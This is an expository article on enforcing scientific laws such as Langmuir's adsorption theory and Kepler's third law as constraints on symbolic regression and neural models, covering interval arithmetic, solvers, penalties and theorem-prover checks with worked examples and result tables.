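# Enforcing known scientific laws as logical constraints on learned models

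## What does it mean to hold a learned model to a scientific law?

A learned model is a function whose form or numerical parameters a computer fits to data. Scientists and engineers use such models to forecast the weather, estimate the wear of machines and predict the behaviour of materials. A learned model can match every available measurement and still contradict established science. For example, it may predict that energy appears from nothing, or that gas sticks to a surface when no gas is present. Several families of methods use known scientific laws to catch or prevent such contradictions. Some test a finished model against the laws, sometimes with a formal proof, while others build the laws into the fitting. These methods apply both to human-readable formulas and to neural networks, which people cannot read.

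### Why many models fit the same data

In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form of the function, such as a straight line, and the computer finds only the numbers in it. In symbolic regression, the computer finds the form too. The user supplies variables, constants and operations such as +, × and ÷, and the program searches the expressions these can make for short ones that fit the data closely. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the idea to BACON, a project by Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and others that rediscovered known laws by looking for constant ratios, products and differences among measured quantities. A neural network chains together a very large number of simple functions with adjustable numbers. It can fit complicated patterns closely, but it provides no compact expression to compare with a textbook law.

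The data don't determine a unique answer for either method. *Probabilistic Symbolic Regression for Equation Discovery via Operator-induced and Regularized Symbolic Forests* (2025) points out that algebraically different expressions can give nearly indistinguishable predictions over the observed range. When data are scarce, curves that fit the measurements can still differ between and beyond them. Noise allows even more curves, because the data cannot distinguish between those that stay within the measurement error.

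Adsorption, the sticking of gas molecules to a surface, is a small example. Langmuir (1918), in *The Adsorption of Gases on Plane Surfaces of Glass, Mica and Platinum*, reported ten measurements for methane on mica at 90 K. Each gives the loading q, the amount of gas on the surface, at a gas pressure p. The loading rises from 30.6 at p = 2.7 to 104.0 at p = 122, steeply at first and then slowly. Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2021), in *AI Descartes*, ran symbolic regression on these points, and four of the resulting formulas appear below.

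| Formula for q | Largest relative error on the ten points | Value as p falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| p / (0.00927p + 0.0759) | 12.6% | 0 |
| (8.86p + 13.9) / (0.0787p + 1) | 4.7% | 13.9 |
| (p² − 10.5p − 15) / (0.00892p² − 1.23) | 3.0% | 12.2 |
| (p² + 2p − 1) / (0.00888p² + 0.118p) | 4.9% | minus infinity |

Only p/(0.00927p + 0.0759) gives a sensible prediction when there is no gas, but it fits the data worst. The formula with the smallest error has a denominator that passes through zero near p = 11.7, between the measurements at 8.0 and 12.8, so its predicted loading goes to infinity within the range of the data. A preference for short formulas would help here, since the first formula has the fewest constants, but a theory of adsorption gives a better reason for choosing it.

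### Langmuir's axioms

Langmuir pictured the surface as a fixed number of sites, each able to hold one molecule. Molecules land on free sites and leave occupied ones, and the loading stops changing when they land and leave at the same rate. Cornelio and colleagues wrote this picture as five axioms. An axiom here is one law or definition taken as known about the system, and the axioms together make up the background theory.

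- L1, site balance: S0 = S + S_a. Of the S0 sites, S are free and S_a are occupied.
- L2, adsorption rate: r_ads = k_ads · p · S. Molecules land faster at higher pressure and with more free sites.
- L3, desorption rate: r_des = k_des · S_a. Molecules leave in proportion to the number of occupied sites.
- L4, equilibrium: r_ads = r_des.
- L5, loading: q = S_a.

The constants S0, k_ads and k_des are positive. To get from the axioms to a formula for q, put L2 and L3 into L4:

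k_ads · p · S = k_des · S_a

L1 allows S0 − S_a in place of S. Dividing both sides by k_des and writing K for the ratio k_ads/k_des gives

K · p · (S0 − S_a) = S_a

Collecting the terms in S_a on one side gives K · p · S0 = S_a · (1 + K · p). Dividing by 1 + K · p, and using L5 to replace S_a by q, produces Langmuir's formula:

q = S0 · K · p / (1 + K · p)

Both divisions need a nonzero divisor. In *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover*, Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues (2022) wrote a derivation of this kind in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. They had to add conditions like these as explicit premises, though derivations by hand usually leave them out.

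The sensible formula in the table is Langmuir's, with numbers in place of the constants. Matching the two gives S0 = 1/0.00927 = 107.9 and K = 0.00927/0.0759 = 0.122. At p = 17.3, K · p is 2.11, so q = 107.9 × 2.11/3.11 = 73.2, which means gas covers about 68% of the sites. Langmuir measured q = 71.2 at that pressure.

### Constraints on the curve and axioms behind it

We can require some properties of the curve without accepting Langmuir's picture of sites. Fox, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression Using a Computer Algebra System*, used three for the adsorption of a single gas: the loading must go to zero as the pressure goes to zero, the slope of the curve there must be finite, and the loading must never fall as the pressure rises. Each is a functional-form constraint, a condition on the learned function itself. These constraints involve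 only q and p, so anyone with the formula can test them. The formula that gives 13.9 at zero pressure violates the first.

A background axiom may involve quantities that nobody measured. L2 concerns free sites and a landing rate, neither of which appears in Langmuir's table. Since q does not occur in L2, inspecting the curve cannot show whether a fitted formula agrees with L2. Checking this requires deriving a statement about q and p from all the axioms together, which Cornelio and colleagues' system AI-Descartes does with an automated theorem prover.

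In this example the axioms imply the form constraints. Langmuir's formula is zero at p = 0, and its slope, S0 · K/(1 + K · p)², is finite there and never negative. But the constraints do not imply the axioms. The straight lines q = p and q = 1000p satisfy all three constraints, yet both exceed S0, the upper limit on loading in Langmuir's theory, when p is large enough.

The weaker conditions are safer to assume because they come from general thermodynamics. They hold, for example, on a surface with two kinds of site, where L1–L5 do not. They still have exceptions. Fox and colleagues note that the BET (Brunauer, Emmett and Teller) theory, in which molecules pile up in layers, breaks the rule that loading never falls, because its formula has a singularity at the pressure where the gas turns to liquid.

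### Consistent and derivable

A formula is derivable if it follows logically from the background theory. It is consistent if it does not contradict the theory, which is a weaker requirement. Without L4, the remaining axioms still define the two rates but no longer relate the loading to the pressure. Every curve that stays between 0 and S0 is then consistent with the theory, including the flat line q = S0/2, but none is derivable. With L4 restored, each choice of constants leaves exactly one curve. The two notions therefore coincide when a theory is complete enough to fix q at every pressure.

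A short proof can show that a formula is inconsistent with the axioms. At zero pressure, the adsorption rate is zero by L2, so the desorption rate is zero by L4, the number of occupied sites is zero by L3, and q is zero by L5. A formula that gives q = 13.9 at zero pressure therefore contradicts the axioms, however well it fits the data.

L1–L5 set no values for S0 and K, so the fitted number 0.0759 cannot be derived from them. Cornelio and colleagues therefore replace each number in a fitted formula with an unknown constant and ask whether the formula can be derived for some choice of those constants. When they call a fitted formula derivable, they mean that its form is derivable.

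### Checking a finished model and steering the fit

Researchers can apply laws after fitting a model or during the fitting. Cornelio and colleagues fitted models to data alone, then checked the results with their theorem prover. Such a check can reject a model but cannot repair it. Researchers can also use the laws to steer the search or training, which influences the model they end up with. Fox and colleagues did this by testing candidate formulas against the constraints during the search.

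Steering can be soft or hard. A soft constraint adds a penalty for violations to the error that fitting is meant to reduce. The fitted model may then violate the law slightly if doing so improves its match to the data. *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (2026) names physics-informed neural networks as the best-known example and notes that the penalty does not guarantee that the law holds everywhere, during training or afterwards.

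A hard constraint is one the model cannot violate, either because its design prevents violations or because a later step corrects them. For adsorption, one could write the loading q as a function of pressure p, q = p · g(p), and fit only g. The loading is then zero at p = 0 as long as g is finite there. For neural networks, a common method is a projection layer, a final step that moves an output to the nearest point satisfying the constraints.

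A model that meets one condition can still violate others. Cornelio and colleagues also tried adding an artificial data point close to p = q = 0, which encourages zero loading at zero pressure but doesn't guarantee it. One resulting formula was (p² + p)/(0.00890p² + 0.106p − 0.0311). It equals zero at p = 0, but its denominator is negative until p reaches about 0.29, so it predicts a negative amount of gas at pressures just above zero.

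### Three senses of "reliable"

People want models to obey scientific laws because they want reliable models. "Reliable" can mean that a model's outputs obey a stated law, that they are accurate (close to what an instrument would measure), or that the model holds outside its training data, at pressures or temperatures nobody has tried. A proof or a hard constraint guarantees the first, but the other two need separate evidence.

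Saying that a model obeys physics means little without specifying which law it obeys. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a review of work on predicting when equipment will fail, found no shared definition of "physical consistency". Some studies used the term for conservation laws, some for the rule that wear never reverses, and some only for the requirement that a quantity such as a battery's charge stay within its possible range. The review warns that enforcing only part of the physics can mislead when the omitted part becomes dominant.

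A model can obey the law and still be inaccurate. Cornelio and colleagues also fitted 17 measurements of isobutane on silicalite, a porous mineral. One result, p/(0.709p + 0.157), has exactly Langmuir's form. The prover derived it from the axioms, and it satisfied all five form constraints that Cornelio and colleagues use, which are the conditions above plus positive loadings and a finite ceiling. At the lowest measured pressure, 0.07, it predicts a loading of 0.34, while the measured value is 0.695. The logic is sound, but L1–L5 allow for only one kind of site, and a theory with two kinds describes this material much better.

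*Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (Lassen, Thomson and colleagues, 2026) states the general point for systems that change over time. Adding another correct law can never increase the maximum distance between the true dynamics and a candidate model that satisfies the known laws, but it may leave that distance large. In the extreme case of the adsorption constraints, the distance is infinite because q = c · p satisfies all three for any positive c.

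A model can also be accurate without obeying the law, as the table of methane formulas showed. In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to continue the motion of a frictionless pendulum, whose energy should stay constant. Its mean squared error was only 0.00034, but the energy variation along its predicted paths was about 0.023, in units where the energies of the simulated pendulums span roughly 14. This was 36,000 times the variation along the true paths, but the ratio is so large because the true energy varied only by numerical error. The violation was small, but it could not be detected from the prediction error. According to *Parametric Matrix Models for Emulation in Nuclear and Many-Body Physics* (2026), this can happen because processes with different conservation properties can generate the same data.

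Obedience and accuracy together still do not settle what happens outside the data. Two other isobutane formulas from Cornelio and colleagues satisfy all five form constraints and have largest errors of 10% and 14%:

(1.74p² + 7.61p) / (p² + 9.29p + 0.129)

(4.78p² + 26.6p) / (2.71p² + 30.4p + 1)

At p = 0.01, a seventh of the lowest pressure in the data, they predict loadings of 0.34 and 0.20. Both satisfy the law, but at most one can be right. Fox and colleagues had the same problem. After they discarded every formula that broke a constraint, different formulas of similar accuracy and length remained.

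The law may also stop applying to the system being modeled. A model built to conserve energy cannot represent energy loss, so it becomes the wrong model once the real system has drag, as *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* (2026) points out.

Researchers seldom test for all three properties. In *On the post-hoc Evaluation of PDE Discovery*, Mathevon, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evaluations of 36 equation-discovery methods. (A PDE, or partial differential equation, is the usual form of a law about change in space and time.) Predictive accuracy was measured for 27 of the methods. By the count in their table, only four were checked against any physical law and six were tested under new conditions. In their own experiments with two discovery algorithms, ranking the same equations by extrapolation or physical properties instead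 of accuracy could completely reverse the order.

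## How are constraints on the shape of a formula checked and imposed?

A functional-form constraint usually covers infinitely many inputs. For example, "the loading never falls as the pressure rises" is a claim about every positive pressure, so evaluating a formula at a few pressures cannot prove it. Some methods for testing such claims can only find violations, some can only rule them out, and some can do both. Speed also matters, because a symbolic regression run may produce hundreds of thousands of candidate formulas.

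### Units and sample points

A sum makes sense only if its terms have the same units, and functions such as exp and log accept only pure numbers. A program can check both rules with little computation by working through the formula from the inside out, without calculating any values. For example, Langmuir's formula adds K · p to 1, so K must have units of one over pressure. Fitted constants weaken the check because they can have whatever units make the terms match. The formula p² + 2p − 1 passes if the 2 has units of pressure and the 1 has units of pressure squared. Units also don't limit a formula's sign or slope. *Constraining Genetic Symbolic Regression via Semantic Backpropagation* (2024) describes a search that enforces consistent units, though *InsightSR* (2026) still lists enforcing them among the field's difficulties.

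Sampling means evaluating the formula, or its slope, at many points. A single violation shows that the formula breaks the constraint, but finding none doesn't prove that it satisfies the constraint everywhere. The formula (p² + p)/(0.00890p² + 0.106p − 0.0311) from the previous section predicts a negative loading for pressures between 0 and about 0.29. If a program draws 100 random pressures between 0 and 122, Langmuir's highest pressure, the chance that they all miss this range is (1 − 0.29/122)¹⁰⁰, or about 79%. With 1,000 pressures the chance is still about one in ten, and formulas with several inputs need far more points for the same coverage.

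Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2021), in *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression*, call sampling an optimistic check because it can accept a formula that breaks the constraint between the sampled points. A pessimistic check accepts only formulas that certainly satisfy the constraint, but it also rejects some valid ones. Kronberger and colleagues chose interval arithmetic, a pessimistic method.

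### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a range. If x lies in [a, b] and y lies in [c, d], then x + y lies in [a + c, b + d] and x − y lies in [a − d, b − c]. Similar rules cover products, powers and the common functions. Applying these rules once through a formula gives a range that contains all its values over the input region. To test whether a function is increasing, the program applies the rules to its derivative. If the lower end of the resulting range is zero or more, the function never decreases in the region.

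Take f(x) = x³/3 − x²/2 + x/2 for x between 0 and 1. Its slope is x² − x + 0.5, which equals (x − 0.5)² + 0.25 and is therefore at least 0.25. Interval arithmetic puts both x² and x in [0, 1], so the slope comes out as

[0, 1] − [0, 1] + 0.5 = [−0.5, 1.5]

This range contains negative numbers, so the calculation fails to prove that f is increasing. A slope of −0.5 would need x² to be 0 while x is 1. The range includes this impossible case because the rules treat each occurrence of x as a separate variable, which is known as the dependency problem.

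Smaller intervals reduce the error:

| Range of x | Range of x² | Computed range of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.25] | [0, 0.75] |
| [0.5, 1] | [0.25, 1] | [−0.25, 1] |
| [0.5, 0.75] | [0.25, 0.5625] | [0, 0.5625] |
| [0.75, 1] | [0.5625, 1] | [0.0625, 0.75] |

Splitting [0, 1] in half is enough to prove that the slope is never negative on [0, 0.5], but not on [0.5, 1]. Splitting the right half again, into [0.5, 0.75] and [0.75, 1], completes the proof. Kronberger and colleagues suggest such recursive splitting as a future improvement.

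The result also depends on how the formula is written. In (x − 0.5)² + 0.25 the variable occurs only once, and interval arithmetic gives the exact range, [0.25, 0.5]. Langmuir's formula, p/(0.00927p + 0.0759), has the same problem. The quotient rule gives a slope with the numerator (0.00927p + 0.0759) − 0.00927p. For pressures from 0 to 122, interval arithmetic places this numerator between −1.06 and 1.21, so it cannot confirm that the curve rises. Once the terms in p cancel, the numerator is 0.0759, which is positive, so the curve must rise. A search that skips this simplification could discard the correct law.

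### Computer algebra, solvers and sums of squares

Fox and colleagues used SymPy, a computer algebra system that manipulates formulas symbolically, for their three adsorption constraints. It computes the limits of the formula and its derivative as the pressure goes to zero. For the rule that loading never falls, their procedure finds the turning points, where the slope is zero, and compares the formula's values at neighbouring ones. This is enough for a smooth curve, which either only rises or only falls between two turning points, but it can fail if the curve has a break. For example, the function 1/(p − 1) has no turning points and falls on both sides of its break at p = 1, but its value rises from −1 at p = 0 to +1 at p = 2. The published procedure doesn't test for such breaks.

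Symbolic calculation can also take a very long time, and Fox and colleagues counted a formula as failing when time ran out. For formulas that include certain functions, no algorithm can always decide whether two expressions are equal. Fox and colleagues used only +, −, × and ÷.

A satisfiability solver takes a list of conditions and looks for values that meet them all. To check that a loading is never negative, the user asks for a positive pressure at which the formula is below zero. The solver either finds such a counterexample or proves that none exists. For the formula with the negative stretch, it might return p = 0.1, where the predicted loading is −5.4. In 2019 Bladek and Krawiec used this in counterexample-driven genetic programming, which checks candidate formulas with a solver during the search and adds the counterexamples to the training set. Unlike random samples, these extra points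 fall where formulas have violated a constraint. *Symbolic Regression Driven by Training Data and Prior Knowledge* (2020) reports three drawbacks of solvers, which are that each query takes a lot of computation, functions such as sin and exp are not fully supported, and the answers are sometimes wrong.

For polynomials, a constraint can also be proved with a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. Writing the slope above as (x − 0.5)² + 0.5² proves that f is increasing for every x. This form is called a certificate. Finding it may take work, but anyone can check it by multiplying out the squares. Semidefinite programming, a standard type of numerical optimisation, can search for such forms efficiently, and a more general theorem extends them to regions bounded by other polynomials. The drawback is the size of the problem, since a polynomial of degree 8 in five variables has up to 1,287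 terms. A polynomial that long is also a poor substitute for a short, readable law.

### Ways to put a constraint into the search

Most of the searches described here use genetic programming. The program keeps a population of formulas, each stored as a tree of operations. It makes new formulas by changing part of one formula or swapping parts between two, and it favours those with low error. The simplest way to impose a constraint is to reject every formula that violates it. A penalty worsens the violating formula's score but leaves the formula in the population, where it can still be used to make new ones.

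A restricted grammar enforces constraints by never generating a formula that violates them. In a search for the law of gravity from the paths of particles, for example, one rule might allow positions to enter only as differences, since the force does not depend on where we put the origin, and another might require the units to match. Schneider, Totounferoush and colleagues (2023) point out in *Probabilistic Regular Tree Priors for Scientific Symbolic Reasoning* that the usual context-free grammars cannot always be combined this way, because the formulas allowed by two of them may not be describable by a third. They instead use a class of grammars over trees, which can always be combined. These grammars also assign probabilities, so they can serve as a Bayesian prior, which states how plausible each formula is before the program looks at the data. A prior can forbid a formula or just make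 it unlikely.

Constraints can also be imposed through extra data points. Kubalík, Derner and Babuška (2023), in *Toward Physically Plausible Data-Driven Models*, trained a neural network whose units are operations such as sin and ×, so that the trained network can be read as a formula. They added synthetic points where training penalises only violations of a known relation, so these points need no measurements. As with any sampling method, the model can still violate the relation elsewhere.

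### Adsorption laws with penalties

Fox and colleagues tested penalties and a prior on four historical datasets: Langmuir's nitrogen and methane on mica, isobutane on silicalite, and nitrogen on an iron catalyst, the last from the paper that introduced BET theory. They used two search programs, PySR and the Bayesian Machine Scientist. PySR is a genetic program, which Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026), in *ERBench*, still call state of the art. The Bayesian Machine Scientist moves at random from formula to formula, visiting each with a frequency proportional to its probability given the data and the prior.

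In PySR, they multiplied a formula's error by a penalty factor for each violated constraint:

L = error × c₁^δ₁ × c₂^δ₂ × c₃^δ₃

Here δᵢ is 1 if the formula violates constraint i and 0 if it satisfies it. (The printed equation reverses these cases, but the text and pseudocode make the intended meaning clear.) A formula's final score also includes a penalty for length. The Bayesian program's original prior favoured formulas whose operations resembled those of 4,080 equations from Wikipedia. Fox and colleagues replaced it with one that lowers the probability of long formulas and of those that violate the zero-loading or finite-slope constraint. The new prior does not include the rule that loading never decreases.

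The table gives the share of generated formulas that passed each constraint, first without and then with enforcement.

| Data | Program | Zero loading at zero pressure | Finite slope at zero pressure | Loading never falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen on mica | PySR | 2.2% → 10% | 33% → 41% | 46% → 59% |
| Nitrogen on mica | Bayesian | 37% → 72% | 67% → 73% | 0.46% → 19% |
| Methane on mica | PySR | 4.1% → 5.7% | 48% → 54% | 61% → 62% |
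| Methane on mica | Bayesian | 33% → 59% | 51% → 59% | 0.51% → 2.5% |
| Isobutane | PySR | 3.4% → 5.5% | 65% → 56% | 68% → 58% |
| Isobutane | Bayesian | 24% → 36% | 46% → 36% | 0.45% → 1.3% |
| Nitrogen on catalyst | PySR | 6.2% → 4.7% | 35% → 30% | 79% → 81% |
| Nitrogen on catalyst | Bayesian | 16% → 85% | 92% → 92% | 0.09% → 2.4% |

The penalties helped most with nitrogen on mica, where PySR found Langmuir's formula only when they were active. The Bayesian program found it either way. For methane, PySR selected a formula with an extra constant in the numerator. This formula violates the zero-loading constraint, but its better fit outweighed the penalty. For isobutane, the penalties made PySR produce more formulas that violated the finite-slope and never-falling constraints. With the constraints on, the Bayesian program generated the correct two-site law, but the constants were so poorly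 fitted that the law's error was about ten times that of the best fit.

One constraint did not suit the catalyst data. The BET formula, which is the accepted theory, breaks the never-falling rule, so the penalties in PySR worked against it. Neither program found the BET formula with or without constraints, so the penalties cannot be the only cause. The data stop short of the pressure at which the BET curve goes to infinity, and formulas that don't go to infinity there fit the data equally well. Fox and colleagues recommend considering carefully which constraints to test and over what range.

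Constraint checking made PySR run about ten times slower, even though the program cached formulas it had already checked. Checking only the finished formulas takes less computation.

### Why rejection can harm a search

Fox and colleagues also tried rejecting every formula that failed a constraint, and found that this severely hindered both programs. The programs search by making small changes to formulas, and getting from one good formula to a better one often requires an intermediate formula that violates a constraint. For isobutane, PySR found (c₁p + c₂)/(p + c₃), which does not go to zero at zero pressure. Deleting c₂ gives Langmuir's form, but the program cannot make that deletion if it has already discarded the first formula.

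Yet the searches that Kronberger and colleagues ran with rejection usually ended with formulas that satisfied the constraints. They tested 19 known formulas from physics and engineering, each with and without noise, and four sets of real measurements. One of their programs assigned the worst possible error to any formula that violated a constraint. Another kept two populations, ranking valid formulas by error and invalid ones by the size of their violations, so that an invalid formula could still have valid offspring. The constraints may partly explain why these results differ from those of Fox and colleagues. A formula with fitted constants equals zero at zero pressure only if the constants take exact values or the structure forces it, whereas many choices of constants can keep a slope positive.

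However, the constrained formulas were less accurate on most problems. Ordinary genetic programming had a lower test error without constraints on 27 of the 42 problems, and on 32 when the program also fine-tuned the constants. Kronberger and colleagues had expected the opposite, since correct constraints add information. They suggest that rejecting formulas slowed the search or reduced the variety of formulas, or that interval arithmetic led to valid ones being rejected. Constraints also made the programs two to five times slower.

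Their evidence on extrapolation comes mainly from plots. For the friction of clutch-like plates, the unconstrained formulas often diverged at temperatures near zero, outside the range of the data. The constrained formulas decreased with pressure and temperature, as expected, although some runs produced poor or even constant formulas. The plots show that the constrained curves obeyed the constraints beyond the data, but their accuracy there is unknown because there were no measurements to compare them with.

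A follow-up, *Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models* (Haider, de Franca and colleagues, 2021), replaced rejection with soft constraints. It minimised the size of each violation separately, alongside the error, so a formula that barely breaks a rule ranks above one that breaks it badly. On 13 physics formulas, 68% of the results from ordinary genetic programming violated some constraint when the data had no noise, and 94% did at the highest noise level. None did with rejection, and at most 1.6% did with NSGA-II, one of the soft methods.

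In their experiments, soft constraints generally worked better than rejection. NSGA-II had a lower median error than the rejecting program in 40 of 52 comparisons and tied in six. The benefit of having constraints at all is less clear. With 10% noise, the best constrained method beat the best unconstrained one on 12 of the 13 formulas, but there were five constrained methods and only three unconstrained ones, and NSGA-II ran only with constraints. Adding rejection to the same genetic program reduced the median error in 21 of 39 noisy cases and in none of the 13 noiseless ones. Haider and colleagues also tested predictions at the edges of the input range, which they had left out of the training data, and concluded that constraints improve extrapolation.

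### Equation search by language models

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used language models to propose the formulas. A model may propose formulas that violate the relevant physics even when it can state that physics correctly. In *Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model first lists statements about the system, such as that bacteria stop growing in extreme heat. People select the correct statements, and the model turns them into small programs that test each proposed formula.

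The penalty in this system grows during the search. Let t be the fraction of the search completed, and define

φ(t) = (Bᵗ − 1)/(B − 1)

which rises from 0 to 1 for any constant B above 1. If s is a formula's score for fitting the data, a formula that breaks a constraint receives (1 − ηφ) · s − αφ instead, where η and α set the strength of the penalty and the factor 1 − ηφ cannot go below zero. Violations therefore cost nothing at first and become expensive towards the end.

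Xiao and colleagues compared this with outright rejection on data for the growth of *E. coli* bacteria. Within the range of the training data, the normalised error was 0.0013 with both methods. Outside that range, it was 0.0016 with the growing penalty and 0.298 with rejection. They attribute the difference to a loss of variety early in the search. That may be right, but a search that got stuck would normally fit the training range worse too, and this one did not. The comparison also covers only one dataset. In another test, they supplied false constraints, such as an optimum temperature of 15°C instead of 37°C, and the results were about as good as with no constraints.

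In *Engineering-Oriented Symbolic Regression* (2026), a language model writes constraints, such as convexity, that guide an evolutionary search for laws of material behaviour. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method that retrains a language model during the search for equations, using physical constraints as part of the feedback.

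*ASPIRE* (Derner, Kubalík and Babuška, 2026) lets an agent based on OpenAI's language model GPT-6.1 Sol choose its own method and write its own code, while separate software checks the finished formulas against the user's requirements. The software checks them symbolically where possible and otherwise by sampling. The result is a proof, a counterexample or no decision. A sampled check that finds no violation counts as no decision.

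One test involved a motor-driven disc with an off-centre weight and dry friction. One requirement was that the disc, at rest and without voltage, must not accelerate away from its equilibrium. All 12 formulas from PySR and PySINDy, another equation-finding program, violated this. Some were accurate. With a suitable set of functions, PySR had an average test error of 0.036 radians, against 0.042 for the agent, a difference smaller than the variation between the agent's runs. These PySR formulas violated the requirement only slightly, but that was enough to rule them out.

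None of the agent's 22 formulas had a demonstrated violation. But the agent had also received a description of the apparatus, so the requirements may not be the only reason. When it received neither, all five formulas it recommended broke the equilibrium rule, with almost the same average error. Of the 66 checks on the 22 formulas, 30 proved that the formula met the requirement and 36 were undecided. The undecided formulas contained minimum and maximum operations, which the agent used to model friction and which the symbolic check could not resolve. The software found no violation in these formulas at 10,000 sample points. The agent had run similar checks itself, and in its notes on four of the five formulas it recommended, it also derived the requirements from the formula, but the software does not assess such arguments.

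## How does a theorem prover test a fitted formula against background axioms?

The checks in the previous section need only the formula. AI-Descartes uses a theorem prover to test a formula against background axioms, which may involve unmeasured quantities. A theorem prover is a program that searches for a proof that one statement follows from others.

### From data to candidate formulas

Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Combining data and theory for derivable scientific discovery with AI-Descartes*, define the system's task by four inputs:

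- The background theory is a set of axioms, written as logical formulas with arithmetic.
- The hypothesis class is the set of formulas that the search may propose. It consists of a grammar, any functional-form constraints, and rules that skip duplicates such as A + B and B + A.
- The data are measured values of the input variables and of the quantity to predict.
- The modeller's preferences are numerical settings, such as the largest acceptable error.

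They assume that the background theory contains no contradictions and is complete, meaning that it includes every axiom needed to explain the phenomenon. Such a theory determines exactly one function for the predicted quantity, written f_B below, even if nobody has worked out its formula.

AI-Descartes then proposes formulas from the data by symbolic regression, using numerical optimisation instead of genetic programming. It lists the possible arrangements of operations as trees and puts a term such as h · m1^a · m2^b · d^c at the end of each branch. For each arrangement, a solver looks for the constants h and the whole-number powers a, b and c that minimise the squared error. The experiments stopped at three levels of nesting. With +, −, ×, ÷ and √, there are 60 arrangements up to that depth, 4,485 up to four levels and more than ten million up to five.

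Kahlmeyer and colleagues call this approach "generate-then-test". Its weakness is that the prover can only approve a formula that the search has found. In their 2021 preprint, Cornelio and colleagues tried the search on 81 formulas from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, with ten noisy data points for each. The candidates included the right formula, allowing for a small error in a constant, in 49 cases. In the other 32, the prover would have had no correct formula to approve. PySR, the next best of the programs they compared, found the right formula in 40 cases.

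### Proof, counterexample or timeout

The prover, KeYmaera X, combines logical deduction with algebra over the real numbers. Each question it receives has the form

(axioms and positivity conditions) → formula

The axioms imply the formula if every set of values that satisfies the axioms also satisfies the formula. If KeYmaera X proves this implication, the formula is derivable. A single counterexample, meaning a set of values that satisfies the axioms but not the formula, shows that the formula is not derivable. The prover may also run out of time, which leaves the question open.

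Cornelio and colleagues produced a counterexample by deleting an axiom. KeYmaera X proves Langmuir's formula from L1–L5, the adsorption axioms given earlier. Without L3, which sets the desorption rate to k_des · S_a, it returned these values instead:

p = 1/2, S0 = 2, S = 1, S_a = 1, q = 1, k_ads = 1, k_des = 1, r_ads = 1/2, r_des = 1/2

The remaining axioms all hold. The sites add up (2 = 1 + 1), the adsorption rate is 1 · 1/2 · 1 = 1/2, the two rates are equal, and q = S_a = 1. But Langmuir's formula gives a loading of 2/3 at this pressure. L3 would exclude these values because it requires a desorption rate of 1. Without L3, Langmuir's formula is consistent with the axioms but can't be derived from them.

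### Measuring the distance from the theory

Fitted constants are almost always slightly wrong, and even a small error makes a formula impossible to derive from the axioms. Cornelio and colleagues therefore also measure the reasoning error, which is the distance between the predictions of a fitted formula f and those of f_B.

The pointwise reasoning error compares f and f_B at the inputs x₁, …, xₘ where measurements exist. One version sums the squared relative differences, and the other takes the largest:

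β₂ = √( Σᵢ [(f(xᵢ) − f_B(xᵢ)) / f_B(xᵢ)]² )

β∞ = maxᵢ |f(xᵢ) − f_B(xᵢ)| / |f_B(xᵢ)|

Replacing f_B(xᵢ) with the measured value gives the ordinary data error. If a formula fits well and the data closely follow the theory, the pointwise reasoning error is nearly the same as the data error and adds little information.

The generalization reasoning error is the largest relative difference over a whole region S:

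β∞,S = max over x in S of |f(x) − f_B(x)| / |f_B(x)|

In the Kepler experiment below, S is the smallest box that contains the data. It includes every combination of values within the observed ranges, even combinations that nobody observed.

The variable-dependence test extends the range of one variable by a factor of ten and recomputes the generalization error. If the error grows, Cornelio and colleagues conclude that the formula treats that variable wrongly or leaves it out.

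These measures matter most when no candidate can be derived from the axioms. The system then discards formulas whose reasoning error exceeds the limit set by the modeller. In a summary of the project, Cornelio and colleagues list simplicity, accuracy and novelty among the other criteria for ranking candidates.

### Kepler's third law

Kepler's third law relates the time two bodies take to orbit each other to their masses and the distance between them. Cornelio and colleagues derive it from these axioms, in which d1 and d2 are the distances of the two bodies from their common centre of mass and w is the angular speed:

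- K1, centre of mass: m1 · d1 = m2 · d2
- K2, distance between the bodies: d = d1 + d2
- K3, gravitational force: F_g = G · m1 · m2 / d²
- K4, centrifugal force: F_c = m2 · d2 · w²
- K5, force balance: F_g = F_c
- K6, period: p = 2π / w

A further axiom, K7, makes the masses, distances and period positive. The data contain only m1, m2, d and p.

By hand, the derivation takes a few lines. K1 and K2 give d2 = m1 · d / (m1 + m2). Substituting this into K4 and setting the two forces equal gives w² = G · (m1 + m2) / d³, and K6 then gives

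p = √( 4π² · d³ / (G · (m1 + m2)) )

The prover can compute reasoning errors without this formula because the period p is already a variable in the axioms. Take the fitted formula √(0.1319d³), with the distance in astronomical units (the distance from the Earth to the sun) and the period in thousands of days. For the Earth it gives 0.3632. The system enters the Earth's mass and distance along with the axioms and asks KeYmaera X to prove

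|0.3632 − p| / p < e

for some number e. The axioms, as entered, force p to be about 0.3651, so a proof exists for e = 0.01 but not for e = 0.005. KeYmaera X answers only whether it has found a proof, so the system finds the smallest workable e by binary search. It tries 0.0075, then a value halfway to the nearest failure, and so on until the remaining gap is 0.0001 or a 20-minute limit runs out. For a region, the system enters ranges for the masses and the distance instead of exact values.

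Cornelio and colleagues ran the experiment on three datasets. One contains the eight planets of the solar system, and another adds 12 planets of the stars Trappist-1 and GJ 667. The third contains pairs of stars that orbit each other, with five pairs in the text but four in the published data table. In the results below, an error of 0.01 means 1%.

| Data | Formula for p | Largest data error | Largest reasoning error at the data | Reasoning error over the region | Passes dependence test for |
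|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar system | √(0.1319d³) | 0.0064 | 0.0052 | 0.0052 | d |
| Solar system | √(0.1316(d³ + d)) | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.76 | none |
| Solar system | (0.03765d³ + d²) / (2 + d) | 0.277 | 0.276 | 0.276 | none |
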